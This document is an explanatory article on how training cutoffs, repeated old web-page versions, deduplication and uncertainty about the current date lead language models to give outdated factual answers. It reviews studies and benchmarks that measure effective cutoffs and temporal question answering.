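# How training cutoffs and uncertainty about the date affect language models' factual answers

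## How a model with fixed training data meets a changing world

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers set its parameters, the numbers that determine those predictions, by training it on a very large body of text. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model for months or years. Meanwhile, officeholders leave, companies change owners and medical bodies revise their guidelines. A time-sensitive fact is one whose correct statement changes over time, such as who holds an office. A model's answer about such a fact may have been right when its training text was new but be wrong when a user reads it.

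An outdated answer can be hard to notice because its wording may not reveal the error. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding when a model's knowledge ends, describes a model that based health guidance on outdated thresholds. The old thresholds were higher and less protective than the new ones, and the answer gave no hint that they might have changed.

### Training, cutoff and period of use

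Most of what a model can recall about the world comes from pre-training, in which developers have it predict the next piece of text and adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pre-trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). A model at this stage continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then post-train it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example conversations that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic describes this sequence for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model. The example conversations contain much less text than the pre-training data, but they include facts and dates of their own.

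The reported cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of how well models can tell what they have learned, lists reported cutoffs of September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and December 2023 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It found no public date for DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Text published after the reported cutoff cannot be in a model's training data. The reported cutoff is a weaker guide to what the model has learned, because the effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge, may be considerably earlier.

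After the cutoff, developers spend some time finishing training and testing before they release the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a product page, gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date, and says Anthropic will not retire it before 9 June 2027. The model's newest training data was therefore more than four months old at release and will be more than sixteen months old by the earliest possible retirement date. Some models stay in use far longer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page that dates from June 2026 or later, still lists Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023.

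Developers could keep training a model as news arrives. According to *LLMLagBench*, they rarely do because this is impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) link the forgetting to the fact that a standard model has no record of which of its facts are new and which are old, so training on recent text alone tends to overwrite the old ones. Developers mostly release a new model with a later cutoff and leave the existing one unchanged.

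### Why a model has no clock

A model's parameters do not change as time passes. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* describes text generation in two steps. The model first turns the prompt, meaning all the text it receives, into a list of probabilities for the next token. After "The dog jumped over the", for example, it might assign 0.77 to "fence" and 0.12 to "ledge". The same prompt always produces the same list. A separate step then picks a token from the list, often with some randomness. If a user asks the same model an identical question in 2024 and in 2026, any difference between the answers comes from that randomness, not from the time that has passed.

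A model can get the current date from its prompt. Most assistants work with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps use it to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to those system prompts do not apply to the API, the interface outside developers use to build on the model, so the same model may have the date in one product and lack it in another.

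OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to remove the current date from their instructions because the model already has it in UTC. The guide does not explain how the model gets the date, but OpenAI probably adds it through a system prompt of its own. The message format that OpenAI published for gpt-oss has one line for the knowledge cutoff and another for the current date. Such lines can be wrong if they are not maintained. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that a hidden system prompt gave GPT-5.4 the current date and a cutoff of June 2024, although the documentation lists 31 August 2025. Another poster reproduced the behavior. The model would not state facts from after June 2024 with any assurance, apparently because the cutoff in the prompt was more than a year too early.

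The cutoff line exists because a model does not reliably identify where its knowledge ends. In an older forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster who appears to work for OpenAI says the company added the line to GPT-4o mini for this reason, and that the model made more mistakes about the previous year's events without it.

A model may also have tools that let it request a web search or the system time, and the software around it adds the result to the prompt. This helps only when the model makes the request. A model that assigns high probability to an old answer, and has no date in its prompt to suggest the answer is outdated, may well respond without using the tools.

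### What an answer depends on

Suppose A coached a football team until 2020, B coached it until 2023, and C has coached it since. In 2026, a user asks two models without web search who coaches the team. One model has a 2022 cutoff and the other a 2024 cutoff.

The 2022 model's training text includes years of match reports that name A as coach, about two years of reports that name B, and none that name C. The 2024 model's training text includes the right answer, but mixed in with a larger amount of text naming the other two. Each report was current at a particular date, and ordinary training mostly discards that date. Dhingra and colleagues point out that a model may read both that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, with nothing to show that the statements belong to different years. They call the result averaging, in which the model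 ends up with low confidence in any of the correct answers. A late cutoff therefore makes the current answer available to a model but doesn't ensure that the model will give it.

The answer also depends on what date the model takes to be the present. If the 2022 model assumes it is 2022, B correctly answers the question as the model interprets it. If the prompt gives the year as 2026, B is four-year-old information. When someone asks for the current year and the prompt contains no date, the model still names one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) traces that year to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the user asks who coached the team in 2018, the correct answer is A, whatever the current year.

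Finally, the fact may have changed between the date of the model's knowledge and the date of the question. How likely this is depends on the fact. Dhingra and colleagues compare the capital of Alaska, which is unlikely to change in twenty years, with its governor, whose name in twenty years is almost impossible to predict. A football team's coach is also hard to predict years ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of teams replace their coach each year, regardless of how long the coach has served. The chance that the coach of 2022 is still there four years later is then two thirds to the fourth power, or about 20 percent. For the 2024 model, the gap is two years and the chance is about 44 percent. So even the 2024 model's answer, C, which happens to be right, had less than an even chance of being right based only on what the model had learned and the usual turnover of coaches.

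A model can handle all of this well without knowing C's name. Given a 2022 cutoff and the date 2026, it could answer that B was the coach as of 2022 and that this may well have changed. That answer is true in 2026, unlike the statement that B coaches the team. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt, asks for roughly this behavior. It gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of reliable knowledge, inserts the current date, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. It also tells the model to give its latest information about current officeholders, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search.

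### Five categories of answer

If each model gives only a name, the simplest way to sort the answers is by whether each is correct in 2026 and, if not, whether it ever was. C is correct. A and B are stale answers, which were once correct and are given here as if they still were. D never coached the team, so naming D is a confabulation, an answer that was never correct.

This sorting leaves out how a stale answer came about. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme to test whether a model's internal activity indicates that a fact has changed. The researchers took dated histories of officeholders, coaches, chairs and owners from Wikidata, a public database, and compared who held each position at a model's cutoff with who held it in April 2026. If the two differ, the fact has drifted for that model. The coach has drifted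 for the 2022 model but not for the 2024 model, though the question is the same. The label does not depend on whether the model learned who the coach was at its cutoff.

Combining drift with the name in the answer gives five categories and two leftover cases. For the question asked in 2026, they are as follows.

| Answer | In 2026 | Model with 2022 cutoff | Model with 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
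| C | Correct | Leftover case (drift-correct) | Stable-correct |
| B | Stale | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| A | Stale | Stale-recall | Anachronism |
| D | Never correct | Confabulation | Leftover case (stable-confab) |

An obsolete-current answer was correct at the training cutoff but is now out of date, and it can be expected even from a model that learned its training data well. The 2022 model names B, who was the coach at its cutoff but has since been replaced. In a stale-recall error, the model names A, who left two years before the 2022 cutoff, so the answer was already wrong when training ended. In an anachronism, the model names a predecessor even though the person who held the post at the cutoff still holds it, so the cutoff did not cause the error. A user who sees only the name B cannot tell whether the model needs newer data or failed to use the data it had.

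If the 2022 model names C, it may have guessed correctly, or its training data may run later than the assumed cutoff. If the 2024 model names D, the answer is a confabulation in the ordinary sense, but Elbadry and colleagues reserve that label for drifted facts and count this case separately. They also warn that an answer matching nobody in the recorded history is not always invented, since the history may be incomplete or the name matching may have failed.

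Their counts give some idea of how common each category is, at least in small models. On 3,511 questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a 2022 cutoff, gave 190 stale-recall answers, 165 obsolete-current answers and 864 confabulations. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with a June 2024 cutoff, gave 71 stale-recall and 56 obsolete-current answers on drifted facts, but 545 anachronisms. The proportions depend heavily on the mix of questions, which covered the years 2010 to 2026, and a later cutoff leaves fewer facts that can have drifted. Still, when Gemma-2-9B wrongly gave a name that had once been correct, the fact usually had not changed since its cutoff, so it is unclear whether newer training data would have prevented the error.

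### Calibration, honesty and the question of classification

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence each, about eighty should be correct.

Honesty, in the narrow sense, means asserting only what one believes. A person who returns from a year at sea and names the former prime minister as the current one is mistaken, but not dishonest in this sense.

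Suppose the 2022 model answers in 2026, without qualification, that B coaches the team. This could be a failure of honesty, a failure of calibration, or something else, such as ignorance of the date. If the same model names A in reply to one wording of the question and B in reply to another, the inconsistency could be evidence about its honesty, or only about the mix of text from different times in its training data.

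## What training corpora show: many versions of the same fact

Most developers keep their training data private, but several groups have published theirs, and researchers can search these collections for different versions of the same page. The largest source is usually Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that releases a new batch, or dump, roughly every month. Developers typically combine many dumps, so a page that stays online for years can enter the training data many times, each time in the version the crawler found on that visit.

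For example, a football team might have had coach A until 2020, B until 2023 and C after that. If a crawler saved the club's page at the end of every year from 2018 to 2023, two copies name A, three name B and one names C. Five of the six copies are therefore out of date, although the newest dump is current.

The text rarely shows which copy is newest. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, examined Wikipedia dumps from different dates and found that more than 97 percent of the documents do not mention the year of their dump.

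### Dating a model's knowledge with perplexity

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff and a way to estimate it. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's perplexity on each version.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the successive tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the text before it, the perplexity is

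exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models tend to have low perplexity on text that appeared often in their training data, so the monthly version with the lowest perplexity is probably close to the version that appeared most often in training.

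One page gives only a weak signal. If two versions differ in a single token, the coach's name, and the model gives the old name a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.05, the perplexity over the 512 tokens that Cheng and colleagues used from each page changes by less than half a percent. They therefore averaged the perplexity across all the pages for each month, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Neighboring months often have similarly low averages, so they recommend treating the cutoff as a range of dates. The month with the lowest average hardly depended on model size, and samples of 100 pages gave results consistent with the full set.

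To compare these dates with the training data, Cheng and colleagues also indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text. For each Wikipedia topic, they retrieved the ten best matches, kept those that differed from at least one monthly version by less than about a fifth of their characters, and assigned each to the month whose version it resembled most.

### What the first open models showed

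Perplexity and document dates agreed most clearly for GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three early families of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2020, which its creators deliberately repeated three times. All three families had their lowest perplexity at about March 2020, and most of the matching documents dated from that month too.

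RedPajama, a later collection with much more Common Crawl text, gave a very different result. It includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, yet the model trained on it fits Wikipedia as of mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents Cheng and colleagues found in the collection were versions from before 2023. They searched using the text of the newer version, which if anything should have favored recent copies.

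Falcon-RW's developers removed every page hosted on Wikipedia from its training data, which runs to February 2023. The model still fits Wikipedia as of about January 2020, because other websites republish Wikipedia articles and those copies stayed in the data.

The result was different when Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, using only models whose web data ended by 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the data ended. A newspaper usually publishes an article once, so the crawls hold no earlier version of it. The problem is likely to be worst for pages that people keep revising, such as an encyclopedia's entry on a football club or a government.

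### Old pages inside new crawls

A Common Crawl dump is dated by when the crawler visited, which may be long after anyone last edited the page. If a fan site copied the club's page in 2021 and never updated it, a 2023 crawl adds another copy that names B. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 dump contains many versions of Wikipedia documents dating back as far as 2016. A developer who adds recent dumps to update a model therefore also adds old text.

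Old text can help or harm a model, depending on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 monthly dumps of web text in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, to see how developers might update a model without starting again. Training only on each new month made the models much worse at predicting older web pages. Mixing older months back in largely fixed this and helped on stable subjects such as mathematics. On fast-changing material, including Stack Overflow answers and the documentation of the programming library PyTorch, the old data could make predictions worse. Using the same proportion of old text for every subject will therefore probably keep too much for some or too little for others.

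### Why deduplication does not leave one current version

Developers try to remove repeated documents, which is called deduplication. The simplest method converts each document's text into a short code and deletes documents with matching codes, so it misses copies that differ by a single character. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty in Falcon-RW's data whose matching passages differed only in their citation numbers, apparently because an editor had added a reference earlier in the article. In C4, a collection made from a single April 2019 dump, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in line breaks. RedPajama's web data even contained ten identical copies of an article on Adam Sandler.

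Fuzzy deduplication also removes documents that are nearly the same. This creates the opposite risk for changing facts, because a page that replaces B with C is nearly identical to its predecessor. A fuzzy method may delete one of the two, and text similarity doesn't indicate which is newer. Li and colleagues deduplicated only within each month, partly because comparing pages across months might remove those where only a few key facts had changed.

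The developers of FineWeb, a large open collection, also deduplicate within each dump, in their case because models trained on data deduplicated across all dumps performed worse. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model, gives their hypothesis that global deduplication discards too many high-quality documents. Deduplicating only within each dump leaves many repeats. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a set of 118 million state-media articles that inherits FineWeb's approach. Keeping only the latest crawl of each web address left 58 million. The English portion fell from 79 million to 21 million, so each English article had appeared nearly four times on average. State-media articles seldom change, so most of these copies probably repeat the same text, but a page that does change could leave a different version in each dump.

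Other developers deduplicate more aggressively. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a web collection of 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies across the whole collection left 12.8 billion, and then removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. However, the surviving version of a page isn't necessarily the latest one.

Pythia provides the best evidence that the number of copies affects the effective cutoff. Its developers trained one set of models on the Pile as published and another on a deduplicated version without the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia dump. Cheng and colleagues found that the model trained on the deduplicated version lost the sharp low point at March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff. They attribute the shift to older Wikipedia text from Common Crawl, which the deliberate copies had outweighed. Deduplication also removed other repeated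 documents, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the Wikipedia copies. Still, it suggests that developers can move an effective cutoff later by repeating the newest version of a source, at least for sources where they can identify it.

### Newer models and corpora

These models are now several generations old. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to somewhat newer ones, all with a reported cutoff of December 2023. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fit Wikipedia as of September or October 2018, depending on the model's size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B fit Wikipedia as of May 2019, and Llama 3.2 1B fit it as of November 2020. These dates precede the reported cutoff by about three to more than five years. If the replication used the original range of pages, it could not have returned a date after April 2023, but that would explain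 only eight months of each gap.

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat these gaps as errors in estimating when the training data ends, and their own estimate from verb tense comes much closer to the reported cutoff. This is a fair criticism of using perplexity to find that cutoff, but Cheng and colleagues designed their method to measure something else. A model can easily have seen text from 2023 and still predict the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

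The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. Comparable effective cutoffs are therefore unavailable for the leading assistants of 2026, and theirs may lag by a different number of years.

Recent work on newer corpora confirms that the period of the training text still matters. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three widely used collections whose crawls together span 2013 to 2025. They trained a separate small model (411 million parameters) on each year of each collection and tested it on every other year. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the error of a model trained on the test year itself. The remaining error was smallest for neighboring years and grew steadily with distance.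 It was also larger when a model was tested on a later year than its training year rather than an earlier one.

The years here are apparently years of crawling, so each slice also contains older pages. That may contribute to the asymmetry, since a 2022 crawl includes plenty of text from 2016, but a 2016 crawl can't include text from 2022. Changes in crawling also caused some of the drift. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest change in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded the range of sites it visited. Their results describe the general character of web text, not individual facts.

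### Are the last months before a cutoff thin?

Crawl lag and deduplication both concern old text that stays in the data. The newest facts could also be at a disadvantage because people have not finished writing about them. A coach's appointment in November 2023 produces news reports within days, but the season reviews, interviews and biographies come later. A crawl from December 2023 would contain several years of writing about a 2018 appointment and only a few weeks about this one.

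Some results fit this account. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined gradually in the months before their cutoffs. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that every model it tested was less accurate on recent events than on older ones. Both results suggest that the training data contains too little about recent events, but accuracy alone cannot establish the cause.

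Anthropic publishes two dates for some models, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff six months earlier, in January 2025. A later version of the page gives a five-month gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none for Claude Opus 4.7, with January 2026 for both dates. Anthropic doesn't explain why the models differ. If the gap came only from the delay before people write about events, Opus 4.7 should have one too.

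In *LLMLagBench*, at least eleven models from nine developers show their first marked drop in accuracy for events of late February 2023, although their reported cutoffs range from October 2023 to July 2025. If the drop came from a shortage of text about recent events, its date should move with each model's cutoff. The shared date suggests that the cause lies in the questions or in the web text that all these developers collected. Crawlers can also lose sources. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent dumps over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them.

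A direct test would count the documents about each month's events in successive dumps and check whether the count keeps growing for years. Without such a count, it is plausible but unconfirmed that corpora contain few documents about the last months they cover because people had not finished writing about them.

### From stored versions to stated answers

None of these measurements shows which version of a fact will appear in a model's answer. An effective cutoff averages over thousands of pages, and each page's perplexity depends on all of its wording, including sentences unrelated to changing facts. A model could fit the 2019 text of most articles and still give C as the coach if C's appointment received heavy coverage elsewhere. The 5,000 pages are also among the most edited on Wikipedia, and less prominent pages may have fewer copies and a different mix of dates.

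A count of versions has a similar limitation. If 80 percent of the copies of a page are old, the model will not necessarily give an old answer 80 percent of the time, because many of those copies may agree with the current page on the relevant fact. The wording of the question also matters, since a prompt that mentions 2023 may favor text associated with that year. Later training on example conversations can also change the answer.

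## Question-answering experiments: which year's answer a model gives

To find out which year's facts a model gives, researchers ask it questions whose answers change over time, then check its responses against the correct answer for each year.

Dhingra and colleagues built an early test of this kind, TempLAMA, from Wikidata. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries, such as which team the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, each with a year between 2010 and 2020. They also trained two copies of T5, a Google language model, on the same news from 2010 to 2018, one with the year written before each passage and one without. On queries about those years, the dated copy scored 29.6 out of 100 and the undated copy 28.1. On queries about 2019 and 2020, which the news didn't cover, they scored 22.2 and 19.8. When only the dated copy was right, the undated copy had often named whoever was more prominent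 over the whole period. *TiMoE* (2025) goes further and trains a separate model on each slice of time. Standard pre-training still merges all periods, and the experiments below mostly concern models trained that way.

### Llama 2's answers fit 2019 best

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested what such a model answers when the question contains no date. They collected Wikipedia tables that list something by year, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and kept 20,148 questions with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The average question has nearly sixteen, and for almost all of them the answer changed after 2019. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and judged 185 correct.

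They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, recall (R) is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "Maria Lopez Garcia" and the model answers "Maria Lopez", precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the 100-point scale used here.

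Zhao and colleagues scored each answer against the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. In the football example, the answer B scores 100 for 2021 and 2022, when B was the coach, but zero for 2018. They then averaged each year's scores over all the questions, and the year with the highest average is the one the model's answers fit best.

For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, that year was 2019, although its pre-training data ran to September 2022. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 17.2 for 2022 and 19.8 for 2021. When the researchers instead credited each answer with its best score for any year, the average was 55.9, so many of its answers had been at least partly right at some time. That average somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because a wrong guess is more likely to overlap with a correct answer when a question has sixteen of them.

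Ordinary assistant training didn't remove the lag. Tülu 2, an assistant made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning, scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly below the original model.

### Three ways to move the answers to a later year

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make Llama 2 give its newest answers. Their simplest method was a dated prompt, which added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and put five example questions with their 2022 answers before it.

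The researchers also fine-tuned the model to a target year, using 5,000 questions paired with that year's answers. The questions contained no dates, so the model could improve only by changing which year it answered for by default. They chose questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because training on unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make things up.

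A model may not have learned the 2022 answer to every question, so the researchers designed adaptive fine-tuning. For each training question, they sampled ten answers from the model and compared them with the correct answer for 2022, then 2021, and so on backwards until a year's answer matched well enough. They trained the model to state that year and then give that year's answer. The method is meant to make the model give the latest answer it has learned and the year that answer comes from.

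| Llama 2 70B | Score for 2022 | Score for 2021 | Score for best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt dated 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the model's score for that year by 62 percent. The same method also works backwards in time, and fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times its previous level.

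### Newer answers were present but not selected

Several results suggest that fine-tuning raised Llama 2's scores mostly by changing which of its stored answers the model gave, rather than by teaching it new facts.

The dated prompt is the clearest evidence that the newer answers were already in the model. It leaves the parameters unchanged and contains only five answers, all to other questions, yet it produced nearly the same gain as fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiment, Zhao and colleagues made sure no test question came from the same Wikipedia page as a training question, and the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones. The score for 2022 also rose by more than ten points while the score for the best-matching year stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the model was replacing answers that were correct in earlier years with newer ones.

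Practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same kind of questions but with answers from random years, its answers did not generally move toward the present. Training on Natural Questions, an older question set, moved them toward 2017, perhaps because its creators collected much of their material around then.

Selection explains only part of the lag. Even the fine-tuned model scored only 27.9 for 2022, about half its score for the best-matching year. Fine-tuning to 2019 worked better than fine-tuning to 2022, which suggests that many of the newest answers were missing or too weakly learned to recover. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about recent years. Since Meta has not released that data, they couldn't check which facts the model had seen.

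Putting a date in the prompt may help users get an answer that the model has learned, but it cannot supply one that was missing from its training data.

### What newer models do

Later models still give old answers, but less often. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers with both the outdated answers in popular test sets and current answers found by search. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B came out at about the same time, but the Llama model relied more on outdated answers. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, larger models agreed more with the current answers. The paper conjectures that the larger models' training data covers more recent information.

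The most detailed test of a recent leading model is in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organization and used the changes to write 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither guideline, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent. It chose one of the two that match neither guideline only 3 percent of the time, so most of its wrong recommendations were outdated ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated recommendation 25 percent of the time.

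Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that training data contains less text about newer guidelines, which fits the proposal that corpora have relatively little text about their last months. However, the decline here spans many years, and the newer questions may also be harder.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger studied 317 reversals of official guidance or policy in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026). One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies. All twelve models in the main comparison scored nearly perfectly on medical reversals that long predated their training. On recent medical reversals, accuracy was 64 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 76 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested,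 answered 92 to 100 percent of its questions correctly, depending on the subject. Later cutoffs probably account for some of this improvement. Both medical tests also concern published guidance, which is easier to learn about than a fact such as who coaches a minor football team.

### Changing only the date in the question

A model that has learned when each version of a fact was true should change its answer when the year in the question changes, and only then. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period. All of these periods had ended by 2021, so the models' training data covered them in full.

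The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to a fixed answer under different dates, rather than asking it to write an answer. For example, they compared the probability of "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" with its probability after the same question for 1998. They counted the comparison as correct if the answer was more probable with the correct date. Each fact has an average of 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates. These are years, months or exact days, and the researchers compared only dates of the same kind.

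The five most robust of the 18 models won between 72 and 83 percent of these comparisons. On average, an answer's probability was highest inside the true period and fell steadily with distance from it, so the models had learned roughly when the facts were true. But Ammar Khodja and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted a model as robust on a fact only if it won every comparison for that fact. The best model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, was robust on just 6 percent of the facts, and most of the others on no more than 2 percent.

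This is a very strict standard. With eleven correct and 74 incorrect dates, a typical fact involves about 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right would get them all right for only about 7 percent of facts, so the low figure alone doesn't show that models confuse dates badly.

Models made errors even on dates far from the start or end of the period when a fact was true. For facts on which models won at least 95 percent of comparisons, 28 percent of the remaining failures involved a date more than one full period away from the middle of the true period, and 9 percent involved a date at least three periods away. For an eight-year presidency, three periods is 24 years. Adding detail to a date also caused errors, even though a fact that was false throughout 1998 was necessarily false in November 1998. When the five most robust models won every comparison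 for a fact with one kind of date, such as years, they failed with another kind, such as months, 38 percent of the time.

TimeStress measures probabilities, so it doesn't establish what the models would write. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, examined written answers from six models, including GPT-4. In their opening example, a Mistral 7B model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992 but wrongly gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

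They then took 3,000 questions about news events, each ending with a year, and altered the year in several ways. Replacing it with an equivalent phrase such as "5 years ago", counted from the year the model took to be the present, turned 28 to 50 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones. Moving the year to the start of the question helped slightly. Removing the year made only 40 to 49 percent of the correct answers wrong. The rest stayed correct either because the question had only one possible answer or because the model's default happened to be right, so a correct answer to a dated question is weak evidence that the model used the date.

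Wallat and colleagues also reversed questions. A model that can name the US president in 2005 should be able to say when George W. Bush was president. On a set of Wikidata facts, GPT-4 answered 31 percent of the forward questions correctly, but answered both the forward and reversed versions correctly for only 17 percent. The other models failed the reversed version of a larger share of the forward questions they had answered correctly.

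The researchers report that rewording questions can improve answers by up to 55 percent. That figure, averaged over three models, compares questions from which they had removed the year with the same questions after they put it back at the front. Most of the improvement therefore comes from restoring the missing year, and the practical advice is to state the year.

Guan and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for a newer model. When they asked what an earlier guideline recommended and gave its year, models were 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on the current guideline. In one comparison, GPT-5 was right about the current guideline 80 percent of the time and about the earlier one 38 percent of the time. A model that gives the current recommendation regardless of the year in the question will do well on ordinary questions but fail these.

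They also took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the model agreed with the old statement and with the new one. Ideally its answers would switch once, in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for 3.6 percent of the guidelines. For 13 percent it favored the new statement in every year, and for 78 percent its answers formed no coherent pattern. These numbers need some caution because the percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so the sample was probably just 55 guidelines, and 3.6 percent would be two of them. Each guideline also requires 54 answers, and the correct response is unclear for years before the older version existed. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, had fewer incoherent patterns than GPT-5, but mainly because it agreed with both statements in every year for more than half of the guidelines.

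A model can answer a question correctly but get the dates wrong, for instance by naming the right president of Italy and giving the wrong dates for the term. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models first on their answers alone and then on their answers together with the dates they gave. Many responses that passed the first test failed the second.

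Together, these experiments suggest that a date in the question makes a model more likely to give some versions of a fact, but does not reliably make it give the right one. Other features of the wording can then determine which version it gives.

### Conflict between stored versions

If training text supports both A and B as the coach, a model may give either, depending on the question's wording and on chance. Researchers call this intra-memory conflict. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this conflict also makes a model harder to correct.

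Their data set contains 2,500 static facts, which have one answer, such as who someone's father was; 2,495 temporal facts, whose answers change; and 694 disputable facts, on which people disagree. The disputable facts come from Wikipedia articles where editors repeatedly reversed each other's changes. The researchers could not search the models' training data for competing versions of a fact, so they used Wikidata's edit history as a substitute. They counted a fact as temporal if editors had changed its entry more than once and as static if they had never changed it. This is a rough guide, since editors also correct mistakes.

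To measure conflict they used semantic entropy, a method from earlier work by other researchers. One asks a model the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning, so that "C" and "The coach is C" count as the same answer. If the groups have shares p₁ to p_k, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_k ln p_k).

Suppose a model names C in five of ten answers, B in three and A in two. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03. If all ten answers name C, the entropy is zero. If the model has learned nothing about the team and names five invented people twice each, it is 1.61. High entropy can therefore mean either that a model has learned several versions of the answer or that it has learned none.

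Marjanović and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from the probabilities that the model assigns to its sampled answers instead of from counts, so their values are on a different scale. They tested three models with about seven billion parameters. Entropy was slightly higher on temporal than on static facts for Mistral (11.7 against 11.5) and Qwen2 (11.1 against 10.4), but slightly lower for Llama 2 (17.4 against 17.7). The researchers conclude that changing facts produce more internal conflict, but the semantic entropy results give that conclusion little support.

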